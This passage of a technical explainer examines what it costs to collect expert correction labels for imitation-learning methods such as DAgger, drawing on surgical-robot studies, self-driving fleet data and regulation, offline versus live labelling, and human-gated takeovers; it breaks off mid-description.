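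Using a single labeller removes the conflict from the data, but surgeons still disagree, and the policy copies one person's habits, good and bad. Software might label some things more consistently. Pescio and colleagues report that programs can match or beat most human raters at identifying certain structures, but do poorly when something intermittently hides the anatomy. A robot would also most need to ask for help at those moments.

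### A surgeon with both hands full

A surgeon who closes a wound with a running stitch holds a needle driver in one hand and forceps in the other. After every stitch, an assistant finds the trailing thread, pulls it out of the way and keeps it taut. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the assistant's job to a robot in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*.

The robot was a low-cost arm with five joints and a gripper. It had two ordinary webcams, one on the arm and one at the side. To record a demonstration, one person moved a second arm by hand and the robot copied it, while another person drove the needle through a silicone pad and held out the thread. The 160 demonstrations contain 32,374 moments and took about 54 minutes to record. Labelling the same number of moments from the robot acting on its own, at 10 seconds each, would take an expert about 90 hours.

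Wang and colleagues trained four types of policy on these recordings, without any expert queries. ACT predicts actions in chunks, and Diffusion Policy produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. Both learned to interpret images and perform the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0 are larger models that had already learned from other images, text and robot data. In the main test, a person held the thread still, pointing in a random direction, and the robot had to find and grip it without help. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 attempts.

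| Policy | Usual set-up | Blue drape removed | Camera on arm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | 45% |

The drape test shows that a small change can produce a new state. Removing the blue cloth exposed the table and some clutter without changing the thread, but in 18 of 20 attempts Diffusion Policy no longer moved coherently towards the thread. The inside of the body differs much more than this from one patient to the next.

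Most failures in the usual set-up were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. These errors occurred in 20 to 35 percent of attempts even with all 160 demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues attribute them to the limits of what the cameras can show rather than to the amount of data. If they are right, a surgeon's labels would help little here, because the labels depend on a distance that the network cannot determine from the images.

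In the live trial, the best policy, π0, worked with a surgeon who sewed five rounds of five stitches on a silicone pad. The robot handled 23 of the 25 stitches correctly, or 92 percent. With so few stitches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 98 percent. Three of the five rounds had no failures. If every stitch independently had a 92 percent chance of success, a 20-stitch closure would finish without interruption about 19 percent of the time.

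Both failures came on the fifth stitch. The free thread gets shorter with every stitch, which may make it harder to catch, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. In both cases, the gripper went so far wrong that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct the robot.

The surgeon also helped by making small adjustments, such as nudging the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. Wang and colleagues allowed this because surgeons do the same for human assistants. That is a fair test of usefulness, but it makes the 92 percent hard to compare with the 75 percent in the main test, where nobody could help. The nudges don't help train the robot either, because they move the thread to suit the robot, whereas a label would have to state how the robot should have moved to reach the thread.

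To give such a label on the spot, the surgeon would have to specify five joint positions and a gripper opening, or put down an instrument and take hold of the second arm. Although the surgeon was within reach of the robot throughout the trial, answering any such query would have interrupted the operation. A second person could answer from the controls instead, but then the team would still need the assistant the robot was meant to replace.

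### Surgeons who are elsewhere

Inserting a vascular shunt, a temporary tube that restores blood flow through a damaged vessel, usually takes a surgeon and an assistant. A surgeon at another site might be free to help. *A Trimodal Framework for Robot-Assisted Vascular Shunt Insertion* (Dharmarajan, Panitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a da Vinci research robot with one mode for working with a surgeon in the room, one for a surgeon who controls it remotely, and one for when no surgeon is available.

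*Robot-Assisted Vascular Shunt Insertion with the dVRK Surgical Robot*, a later version of the work, reports results on artificial vessels of several sizes, colours and materials. The success rate was 65 to 100 percent with a surgeon in the room, 100 percent with a remote surgeon, and 75 to 95 percent without a surgeon. The robot's mode of operation differs from case to case, so these rates do not show that a surgeon in the room does harm. The remote surgeon controlled the robot, which yields demonstrations but no answers to expert queries.

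Surgeons have also used remotely controlled robots on patients. In November 2025, Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Remote robot-assisted neurovascular procedure, a first* described a diagnostic procedure on a patient at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, with the surgeon at another hospital. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that the connection between controller and robot still needs adjustment for different networks.

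Distance adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre travels 1,000 kilometres and back in about 10 milliseconds, and cameras, video compression and network equipment usually add much more. Suppose the total delay is 200 milliseconds. At 5 decisions a second, the surgeon is always one decision behind, and an instrument moving at 20 millimetres a second travels 4 millimetres before a command to stop takes effect. That is twice the error that hid the duct in the earlier clip example.

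Delay matters only when the surgeon must act during the operation. An expert who labels a recording afterwards can work from anywhere. This widens the choice of experts and could draw on places with more surgeons to spare, but it doesn't reduce the time each label takes.

### What marketed robots and regulators allow

Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy (Level 0 on the usual scale), according to Pescio and colleagues. The surgeon makes every movement and the robot reproduces it. Hospitals could therefore record many demonstrations, but to run DAgger in an operating room, they would first need a robot with more autonomy than most of those on sale.

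Research prototypes have gone further. Pescio and colleagues describe robots that sewed soft tissue under supervision and matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency. DAgger can also be used in the laboratory if the labels come from a source other than a surgeon. In *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) took their labels from a simulated teacher.

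Device regulation makes it harder to use a policy that keeps learning. In the United States, the FDA authorizes a device as its maker describes it, and a significant change to the software can require a new application. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, setting out the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Changes that stay within an authorized plan need no new application.

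A maker could retrain a surgical policy under such a plan if it fixed the training procedure and the pass marks beforehand and froze the policy between updates. It is harder to see how a plan could cover a robot that learned from each patient and applied what it learned to the next without a check in between. With DAgger, the tests would also have to cover the states that future policies will reach, which nobody can list in advance.

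Clinical trials have separate rules, under which a significant change to the design of a high-risk device generally needs the FDA's approval before the trial can use it. If the FDA counted retraining as such a change, it would have to approve each new round of DAgger before the trial could use the retrained policy on another patient.

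## What a driver's answer costs on public roads

Drivers are far easier to find than surgeons. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, so a company that wants driving labels can hire an expert within days. Relying on those experts on public roads is still difficult, because an unfinished driving policy endangers people who never agreed to take part, the events most worth labelling are rare, and a fleet in service needs staff on call day and night.

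### People who never agreed to take part

DAgger requires the learner to reach bad states, and on a street those states involve other people. Unlike a patient in a surgical robot trial, a cyclist next to a test car hasn't signed a consent form and can't know which version of the software is steering.

The risk depends on how good the policy already is. Bojarski and colleagues' car needed a person to steer for about 72 seconds of each hour, so a driver could keep collecting corrections. In 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported only 21 disengagements, or switches from automated to human control, in more than 600,000 miles, according to a 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. As a policy improves, its mistakes endanger fewer people, but each new correction takes longer to collect.

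Even a mature policy can fail on public roads. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall after some robotaxis had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. But Waymo also counted 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. It gave that figure in its reply to questions Senator Markey sent to seven self-driving companies, published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). If the figure is right, a finished policy may be safer for a cyclist than the driver it replaces. A learner in an early round of DAgger has no such record, and nobody can compile one without letting it drive.

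### A hundred labels of a rare event

Twenty-one disengagements in 600,000 miles is about one every 28,600 miles. To see 100 of them, test drivers would need to drive about 2.9 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that would take 114,000 hours, or about 63 years of full-time work for one driver. If only one in 20 disengagements is the kind the engineers need, such as a closed ramp with a missing barrier, collecting 100 examples would take about 57 million miles and 2.3 million hours.

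If a test driver costs $30 an hour, the 100 disengagements cost $3.4 million, or $34,000 each. At 10 frames a second, a five-second event contains 50 frames, so each labelled frame costs about $690. The surgeon who labelled an hour of robot surgery at a desk cost about 23 euro cents per label, because every state in the recording was useful and the surgeon never had to wait for one.

The rate is uncertain because it is old, comes from one company, and depends on what that company counts. In the same letter, the senator's office cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day, and says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. At that pace, 100 interventions take less than four shifts. The operator's total probably includes everyday hesitations that never reached the official count. Those are easy to label, but the policy can learn the least from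 them about avoiding a crash.

Ordinary miles add little to training, so most of the driver's hours go to finding rare events. At 10 frames a second, 114,000 hours contain 4.1 billion frames, and the 100 events supply 5,000 of them, or one in 820,000. If the network is typically off by a tenth of a degree on ordinary frames (a squared error of 0.01) and by 10 degrees on the rare ones (a squared error of 100), the rare frames raise the average squared error from 0.01 to only 0.01012. Correcting them would barely lower the average that training minimizes, so engineers have to pick these frames out and give them extra weight.

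Miles driven without an incident are some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem. Nuro, another of the seven companies, reported more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incident. When a count is zero, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the distance, so Nuro's true rate could still be as high as about one at-fault incident every 570,000 miles.

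### What the law requires

Rules that California approved on April 28, 2026 require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver in the car, and then without one, before applying to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase of testing must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. At 35 disengagements per million miles, a car would average fewer than two in 50,000 miles, with a 17 percent chance of none. The requirement can catch a car that fails often, but it can't show how a car handles rare events.

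California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take physical control at any time. The driver must have held a license for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt anyone, and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The manufacturer must teach defensive driving, including how to recover from hazardous situations through practice, and match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system. Before testing on public roads, the manufacturer must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads and reasonably conclude that the car is safe there.

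These rules make DAgger hard to use in its original form. The first rounds would have to take place off public roads, since nobody could reasonably call the early policies safe. Randomly switching control between expert and learner also seems incompatible with the rules if one person both labels and supervises, because the driver's commands would take effect only on some steps and the driver couldn't always take control immediately. A separate safety driver, as in the tests of Kelly and colleagues, avoids this problem.

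Texas regulates the later stage by requiring companies to get state authorization before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, under Texas DMV's *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026), the car must, among other conditions, obey traffic law, carry a recording device and be able to bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails. The rules don't require a company to cover a set mileage with a driver first. When the City of Dallas asked the state to demand crash histories, the department replied that the law did not allow it. People who share the road with these cars can now at least complain through a public process that Texas DMV (2026) opened when enforcement began.

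In Great Britain, an ordinary trial of a self-driving vehicle needs a safety driver who is "ready, able and willing to resume control" (UK government, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, 2026). The pilot scheme is a separate route for services without a safety driver. Its permit regulations took effect on May 15, 2026 (Jones Day, *Driverless vehicles on British roads*, 2026). A safety driver who works in a passenger service during the pilot period must also hold a taxi or private hire license (Digital Policy Alert, *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*).

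According to a comment in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. Under the old ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 operators on duty.

### Advice to a driverless car

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat can still send an expert query. In *remote assistance*, the car sends a remote worker data about a situation that its software classifies as ambiguous. The worker gives advice, but the car's own system keeps control of the steering and brakes. California distinguishes this from *remote driving*, in which a remote person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The state requires remote drivers to have a state permit and a record much like a test driver's. Remote assistants need a valid license,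 plus training and certification for each type of request.

Motional, which also runs robotaxis, described a typical case to the senator. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, stops, and sends an agent the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear. In an example from Waymo, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

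This kind of advice doesn't include a steering angle. At 10 decisions a second, a ten-second lane change takes 100 steering commands, and the car's software computes all of them. The agent judges one scene, usually while the car is stopped or moving slowly, and doesn't give the correct action for any of the 100 states that follow. The answer therefore can't serve as a label for training a steering network.

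An agent's answer can be used as a training label for a policy that chooses between plans. Motional wrote that plans reviewed by its agents, combined with data from the car, can become training data that reduces the need for help. It also reported that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now, which it credited to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional did not give totals, so these percentages don't show how far the number of requests fell. They also don't show whether the agents' answers contributed. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, described using poorly handled sessions to retrain the agents themselves.

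Agents also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the seven replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Every company had given assurances that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the sensors can check the advice, as with the cyclist. But a car that asks because it can't interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation.

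### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Only Waymo's letter, of the seven, gave a head count. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for more than 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars were on the road at once. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. A test driver covers 25 miles in an hour, so putting one in every moving car would have taken about 4,000 full-time drivers.

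The staffing figures alone don't establish that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input, which is the conclusion drawn in the comment quoted by Human Progress. Waymo wrote that an interaction typically lasts seconds. If each one took 30 seconds, 70 busy agents could give 8,400 answers an hour while the fleet drove about 24,000 miles, or one answer every 3 miles. If the agents were busy a fifth of the time, the cars would get an answer every 14 miles, when the fleet was driving about 10 miles per paid trip.

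The frequency of requests for help would settle the matter, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers, and said that requests per mile have fallen. Outsiders can't check either statement. The staffing figures are also becoming outdated. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, where they kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

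The companies were more open about transmission delay. The table combines their letters with what they later told the senator's staff.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad (medians) | No; a 2 mph tool for leaving a traffic lane, used only in training |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | No |
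| Zoox | at worst 333 | No |
| Aurora | not disclosed | No |
| Tesla | not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |

The senator's office treats these delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote assistance. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds and 67 metres in five seconds. A person needs seconds to read a scene and reply, so a faster connection would not let an agent steer the car around a child. The car has to act without waiting for an answer. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

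Delay matters more at Tesla, where operators may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The operators' steering commands could serve as labels, but only for very slow driving.

### Corrections from customers' cars

Some carmakers get corrections from the customers who drive their cars. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving, which still requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out. Suppose a million owners each drive 20 miles a day with such a system on, and it needs a serious correction at Waymo's 2020 rate. The fleet would need 700 serious corrections a day and would reach the first 100 in less than four hours.

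Recording takeovers is harder than getting them to happen, because a carmaker can't upload all the data from a million cars. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers that made customers' cars save a clip, such as a disagreement between radar and camera. The triggers produced a million videos of about ten seconds each. Tesla used them to train the network that recognizes other vehicles and estimates their distance and speed, so the labels described the scene and not the right way to steer through it. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving described a single network for city driving, trained on millions of video clips, but didn't give the share of clips that showed a takeover.

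A takeover by an owner is an ambiguous signal. If the owner brakes as the car approaches a junction, the car may have missed a pedestrian, or the owner may have decided to stop for coffee, felt embarrassed by a driver honking behind, or lost patience with a correct but slow turn. The recording looks much the same in each case. A test driver works to instructions and can explain every takeover at the end of the shift. In 2023, Tesla began inviting owners to record a voice message after taking over to explain why they did so.

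Even after filtering, more than half of the selected clips may show no error by the car. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 takeovers correct a real error. A filter that looks for hard braking might keep 40 of those 50, along with 5 percent of the other 950, which is about 48. To get 100 real corrections, the company needs 2,500 takeovers and someone to review about 220 clips. The review takes a few days, compared with 63 years of test driving, so a large fleet still has an advantage despite the ambiguity. But if the company skips the review and trains on every selected clip, the policy also learns to brake at places where drivers simply chose to stop, such as coffee shops.

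The cyclist has not consented to this arrangement either, and the person at the wheel has met a lower standard than a test driver. California's test-driver rules apply to systems at Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's scale, which are meant to perform the whole driving task. A system that needs constant supervision normally counts as Level 2, so its owner needs only an ordinary license, without special training or a ten-year check for drunk driving. The new rules also cover vehicles "designed with the goal" of reaching the higher levels. If a carmaker uses its customers' corrections to make the driver unnecessary, the state could argue that this phrase covers its cars.

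## Labels given by an expert who is not in control

In DAgger, the learner usually controls the machine while the expert provides the labels, and people may label worse this way than when they do the task themselves. If the labels were wrong, a surgeon's 50 hours at a desk or a test driver's 63 years on the road would be wasted.

An expert who is not in control can label actions in two ways. In *live labelling*, the learner runs the machine while the expert watches and works a joystick or a dummy steering wheel. A computer records the expert's commands but does not carry them out. In *offline labelling*, the learner runs alone, and the expert later reviews the recording and enters the right action for each state. Some authors also use "offline" for new demonstrations that a person records after watching the robot fail, but in these the person controls the robot.

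### Steering without feedback

People control a machine by watching what their last movement did. A driver who turns the front wheels 3 degrees when 2 would be enough sees the car swing too fast and eases off, so the recording contains both the mistake and its correction. A person who labels the same moment with 3 degrees doesn't see that the angle is too large, because the label doesn't steer the car. If they are labelling live, they may turn further because the car doesn't seem to respond.

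Small steering errors add up quickly. For a car with wheelbase L travelling at speed v, an error of e radians in the angle of the front wheels, held for t seconds, puts the car off course by about

v² e t² / (2L)

At 30 miles an hour, in a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a half-degree error in the angle of the front wheels moves the car 1.2 metres sideways if held for two seconds. A driver would correct the error long before that. A policy also chooses a new steering angle at every frame, so random errors in its training labels partly cancel out. But if the labeller always turns too far or too late, the policy learns to do the same.

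Kelly and colleagues argue that DAgger is prone to such errors at any value of β, the probability that the car follows the expert's command. When β is zero, the expert gets no feedback, and when it is higher, the random switching of control feels like a lag between the wheel and the car. People notice even short delays and adapt to them, so their labels drift from how they normally drive. They may also overcorrect. Pilots who know that a control system is altering their inputs tend to respond more strongly, and the pilot and the system can work against each other.

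The driving experiment supports this argument only indirectly. In simulation, DAgger's rate of leaving the road became unstable in later rounds, as β fell and the learner drove more. Kelly and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that perceived lag had begun to spoil the labels, but they did not measure label quality separately. The instability could also have arisen because a learner that drives more reaches harder states. On the real car, the DAgger policy left the road once in about a kilometre and the cloned policy six times, with one collision each. That test was too short to prove much, but it showed no sign that the labels did harm.

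### Ten students and a robot arm

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked whether labelling the states the learner reaches is worth the effort. They class behaviour cloning as human-centric sampling and DAgger as robot-centric.

Their first test used a program as a perfect expert. They generated 100 random worlds, each a grid of 15 by 15 squares with one goal and penalties on 8 percent of the squares. On 16 percent of moves, the simulated robot slipped to a neighbouring square it had not chosen. With a linear classifier, too weak to represent the expert, DAgger did better than cloning, though neither matched the expert. With decision trees 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. They still did so when 30 percent of the labels were random, although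 both needed more data. These results fit the later theory of Spencer and colleagues, in which cloning is enough once the policy class contains the expert. The random-label result is less informative about human labels, because a person may habitually turn too far, and that error does not average out as random errors do.

Laskey and colleagues also proved that DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies even with unlimited data. In their example, a robot makes three left-or-right choices, but its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left first. In one setting of the example, three quarters of runs then reach a branch where left stays correct. In the other quarter, the robot slips onto a branch where right is correct for the last two choices. So "always left" averages half a mistake per run, compared with one for "always right".

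If DAgger starts from a single demonstration that includes a slip, the data contain one left and two rights, so the first policy is "always right". Each of its runs then goes down the right branch and adds the same three labels, so right always keeps its majority. The chance of this is 1 in 4 with one starting demonstration, but only 1 in 256 with four. Cloning recovers because most new demonstrations go left. The result is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learned policy only with the best policy for the states that the learner visited.

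A similar problem arose with a simulated point mass. The learner's runs took the mass into a region where it was four times heavier, and no single linear rule could imitate the expert both inside and outside that region. Cloning the expert's own runs succeeded because those runs never entered the region.

In the human test, ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm that could only rotate and extend to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, for comparison, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs in two rounds of 20. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and entered movements with a mouse, while an overlay showed the size of each movement. Policies trained on the 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for those trained on the first 20 demonstrations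 and the 40 labelled runs.

Five of the students later demonstrated the task five times each and tried to enter the same movements through the labelling screen. The correlation between their real and entered movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, so the labels accounted for 36 percent of the variation in their real rotations and 5 percent of the variation in extension. The students had steered through these states themselves, so unfamiliar situations cannot explain the mismatch. The change from a game controller to a mouse may explain some of it.

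A study of ten students at one university, with one task and one labelling screen, cannot establish that people are incapable of relabelling robot recordings well, although Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* that past studies found this. Each student had practised on only five runs, and practice may matter a great deal. In *Model-Based Prediction of Operation Consequences When Driving a Car*, people learned with enough practice to follow a moving target when they could not see the result of their own movements.

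The 20-point gap also has two possible causes. The labels may have been poor, or the learner's runs may have been harder to learn from because they wandered into places where the arm had to back up or change direction sharply. A reliable expert would have had to label the same runs to tell which cause was responsible. Two rounds are also too few to show how well DAgger would have performed after ten.

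### A drone among trees

Two of DAgger's inventors helped show that offline labelling can work. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a 420-gram drone to fly through woodland using one camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the policy chose only how fast to move left or right.

In live labelling, the pilot could easily tell which way the drone should go but not how hard it should turn, and often turned too much. The researchers added a line to the camera image that slid sideways with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go. The pilot also reacted late because the drone's movements came as a surprise, so the researchers let the pilot label recordings played at a third of normal speed. If a pilot takes 0.3 seconds to react and the camera records ten frames a second,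 a label arrives three frames late when given live, but one frame late at a third of the speed.

During the flights, the pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent a crash, so the data did not include the most dangerous states. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

After three rounds of training, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park with scattered trees, where the pilot had flown more than 220 metres without hitting one. In dense forest it flew about 40 metres, compared with the pilot's 80. Many failures had little to do with labels. In the park, 29 percent involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow view, and 32 percent involved branches and leaves that were hard to see. Excluding these kinds of failure, the average was about 120 metres in both places.

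The task suited offline labelling unusually well. The pilot had to supply only one number per frame, and its sign mattered more than its size. The drone's response was simple enough to predict with a sliding line. The policy was linear, and in the grid worlds a weak policy like this gained most from the learner's states. The experiment did not compare slowed video with live labelling or with more demonstrations, so the effect of each change is unknown.

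The labelling was also fast. The park flights covered a kilometre at about one metre a second, so replaying them at a third of the speed, or 0.3 seconds per frame, would take 50 minutes. At that pace, a surgeon could label an hour of robot surgery in three hours instead of 50 hours. But the surgeon would have to give eight numbers for each instrument instead of one, while watching instruments that did not follow them.

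### A car half in the wrong lane

If the learner has drifted to the right until half the car is in the next lane, it must steer left to return and then right to straighten up. Drivers often leave out the second movement when they cannot see its effect.

Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, measured this with a return ratio:

(largest heading angle − final heading angle) / largest heading angle

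A ratio of 1 means the driver straightened the car completely, and 0 means the driver never turned back. The main experiment had 17 drivers, all chosen because they made this error in a simulator. In the simulator, their ratio averaged 0.16 when they could not see the road. In a real car, they averaged 1.06 while wearing glasses that blocked their view, almost the same as with normal sight. They could probably feel the car push them sideways. Their individual attempts still varied far more than with sight (a standard deviation of 0.46 versus 0.18). Back in the simulator, the ratio without sight fell to 0.31.

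Xu and Wallis (2018), in *When flow is not enough*, found that the error persisted even when drivers could see optic flow, the pattern of motion a moving viewer sees. A person labelling at a desk doesn't feel the car move, but does see the road and the car's angle to it. This could help, since brief, well-timed glimpses of the road have restored normal steering in a simulator. But those glimpses showed drivers the effect of their own steering, and a recording of the learner's drive can't show labellers the effect of theirs.

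The recording also leaves out the second half of the correction, when the driver straightens up. If the labeller enters "steer left", the next frame still shows the car drifting right, because the learner did something else. The correct label remains "steer left" for as long as the learner keeps drifting. It changes to straightening up only in a later round, once the learner has begun to steer back.

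When a car is halfway across a lane line, finishing the lane change may be as safe as returning. A labeller who labels each frame separately may choose to return in some frames and finish in others, and a policy that averages these labels will drive along the line. Computing the steering from the car's position, as Bojarski and colleagues did for their shifted images, avoids this inconsistency.

### A vessel that has begun to bleed

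Suppose a surgical robot nicks a small vessel and blood covers it within seconds. A surgeon at the controls might press on the spot, watch whether the bleeding slows, and then press harder or move the instrument. A surgeon who labels the recording can say where to press but has to guess how hard, because the recording doesn't show how the tissue would respond to that pressure.

Offline labelling gives the surgeon time to think. They can rewind to see where the vessel was, or look ahead to see where the blood came from. If they look ahead, the label may be right but impossible for the policy to learn, because the policy had only the images up to that moment. The surgeon's hindsight would be more useful for deciding what the robot should have done before the cut.

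The nearest experimental evidence on pressure comes from a robot that stood books upright on a shelf and fitted a belt around two pulleys. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fixed a handle to the robot's arm so that a person could feel what the robot was doing and push it slightly off its path while the policy kept running. A sensor recorded the contact forces. Fifty corrected runs raised the success rate from 40 to 100 percent on the books and from 20 to 70 percent on the belt, in 20 attempts each.

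The best policies without force data scored 45 points lower on the books and 20 points lower on the belt. In the last stage of the book task, the robot had to press the books firmly against the shelf. The policy with force data succeeded every time, while the success rate of a similar policy without it fell from 70 to 35 percent. The person shared control with the robot, so the experiment did not test offline labelling, but it showed that a recorded position can leave out an essential part of a correction. A label in the format of Hansen and colleagues' surgical data records position, orientation and jaw angle, but not pressure.

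### Coarser labels

People who cannot give the exact movement a robot should make may still be able to say what was wrong with the one it made. In Liu and colleagues' system, a person watches the robot, stops it when it goes wrong and types a correction, such as telling it to move left towards the cup. GPT-4, a large language model, receives the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers. It picks either a small movement along one axis, a rotation or a change of grip, and the system adds this to the robot's original action. Because people take a second or two to notice a mistake, the system changes the actions the robot took just before it was stopped.

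The table gives success rates in percent on four simulated tasks, without any physical correction by the person.

| Labels for the moments before the stop | Can | Threading | Nut | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own actions | 73.6 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4, no human correction | 81.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4, short correction | 82.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
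| GPT-4, detailed correction | 84.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 63.8 |

More than half of the 17.8-point gain came without the person's words. Short corrections added only two points to that, and detailed directions added more. The method also needs object positions as text. The simulator supplied these, but a bleeding vessel hidden under blood has no known coordinates to put in the prompt.

Vision-language models, which process images and text, can write labels without such a list. In *CAST* (2025), eleven people checked 440 automatically generated labels for robot recordings. They counted a label as correct if it named only objects in the scene, gave the right direction of movement, and correctly related the movement to the objects. For labels of alternative movements, they also considered whether the movement would have caused a collision. People using these criteria would catch "left" written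 for "right", but they could accept a label that describes a poor way to stop bleeding.

A person can also grade a whole run without saying what the robot should have done. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled their disagreements. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) describes how to train a policy on differences in quality. The method gives every part of a run a quality score, recalculates the scores as new runs arrive, and has the policy aim for the highest level. The policy can combine good parts of different runs, but it cannot learn from the scores how to press on the vessel if the robot never did so in any run.

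Preferences require only a judgement that one movement is better than another. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses human corrections as preferences. In one of its comparisons, the preference method and human-gated DAgger receive the same corrections, so differences in label quality cannot affect the result.

Waymo used ratings for rare driving situations in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Trained raters found the moment in each recording when the car needed to make an important decision. A model proposed paths for the next five seconds, and the raters chose three and scored them from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The raters never had to predict the effect of a steering angle, because each path was already drawn. But they judged each path against the recorded movements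 of other road users, who could not react to it.

These scores capture something that distance from the recorded drive does not, since the two measures agreed only mildly across 19 entries to Waymo's public contest. Researchers also use the scores for training. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used 120 scored scenes to train controllers that adjust a driving model, and kept 358 for testing.

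The ratings are too coarse to teach precise steering. At about 25 miles an hour or more, a path can end up 1.8 metres to one side of a rated path after five seconds and still receive that path's full score. That is about half the width of a lane, so a car that should have stayed in its lane could finish half in the next one without losing points for its position.

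## Takeovers and requests for help

A person who takes the controls gives exact actions and sees the effect of each one, so takeovers avoid most of the problems of labelling a run that the learner controls. They also require fewer labels than DAgger, because the person acts during only part of each run. In *human-gated* methods, a person watches the machine and decides when to step in. In *robot-gated* methods, a program estimates at every step whether the learner can handle the situation, and calls the person if it estimates that the learner can't.

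### Human-gated DAgger

Kelly and colleagues designed human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, for use with human experts. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning. The policy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task and can disagree about what to do.
2. Let the policy run while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the machine has entered an unsafe state, they take over, bring it back to a safe one and return control.
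4. Store the expert's actions as labels, but only from the periods when the expert had control. At the start of each takeover, also log how much the networks disagreed.
5. Add the labels to all the earlier ones, retrain and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, compute a safety threshold from the log.

A gating rule determines whose action the machine executes:

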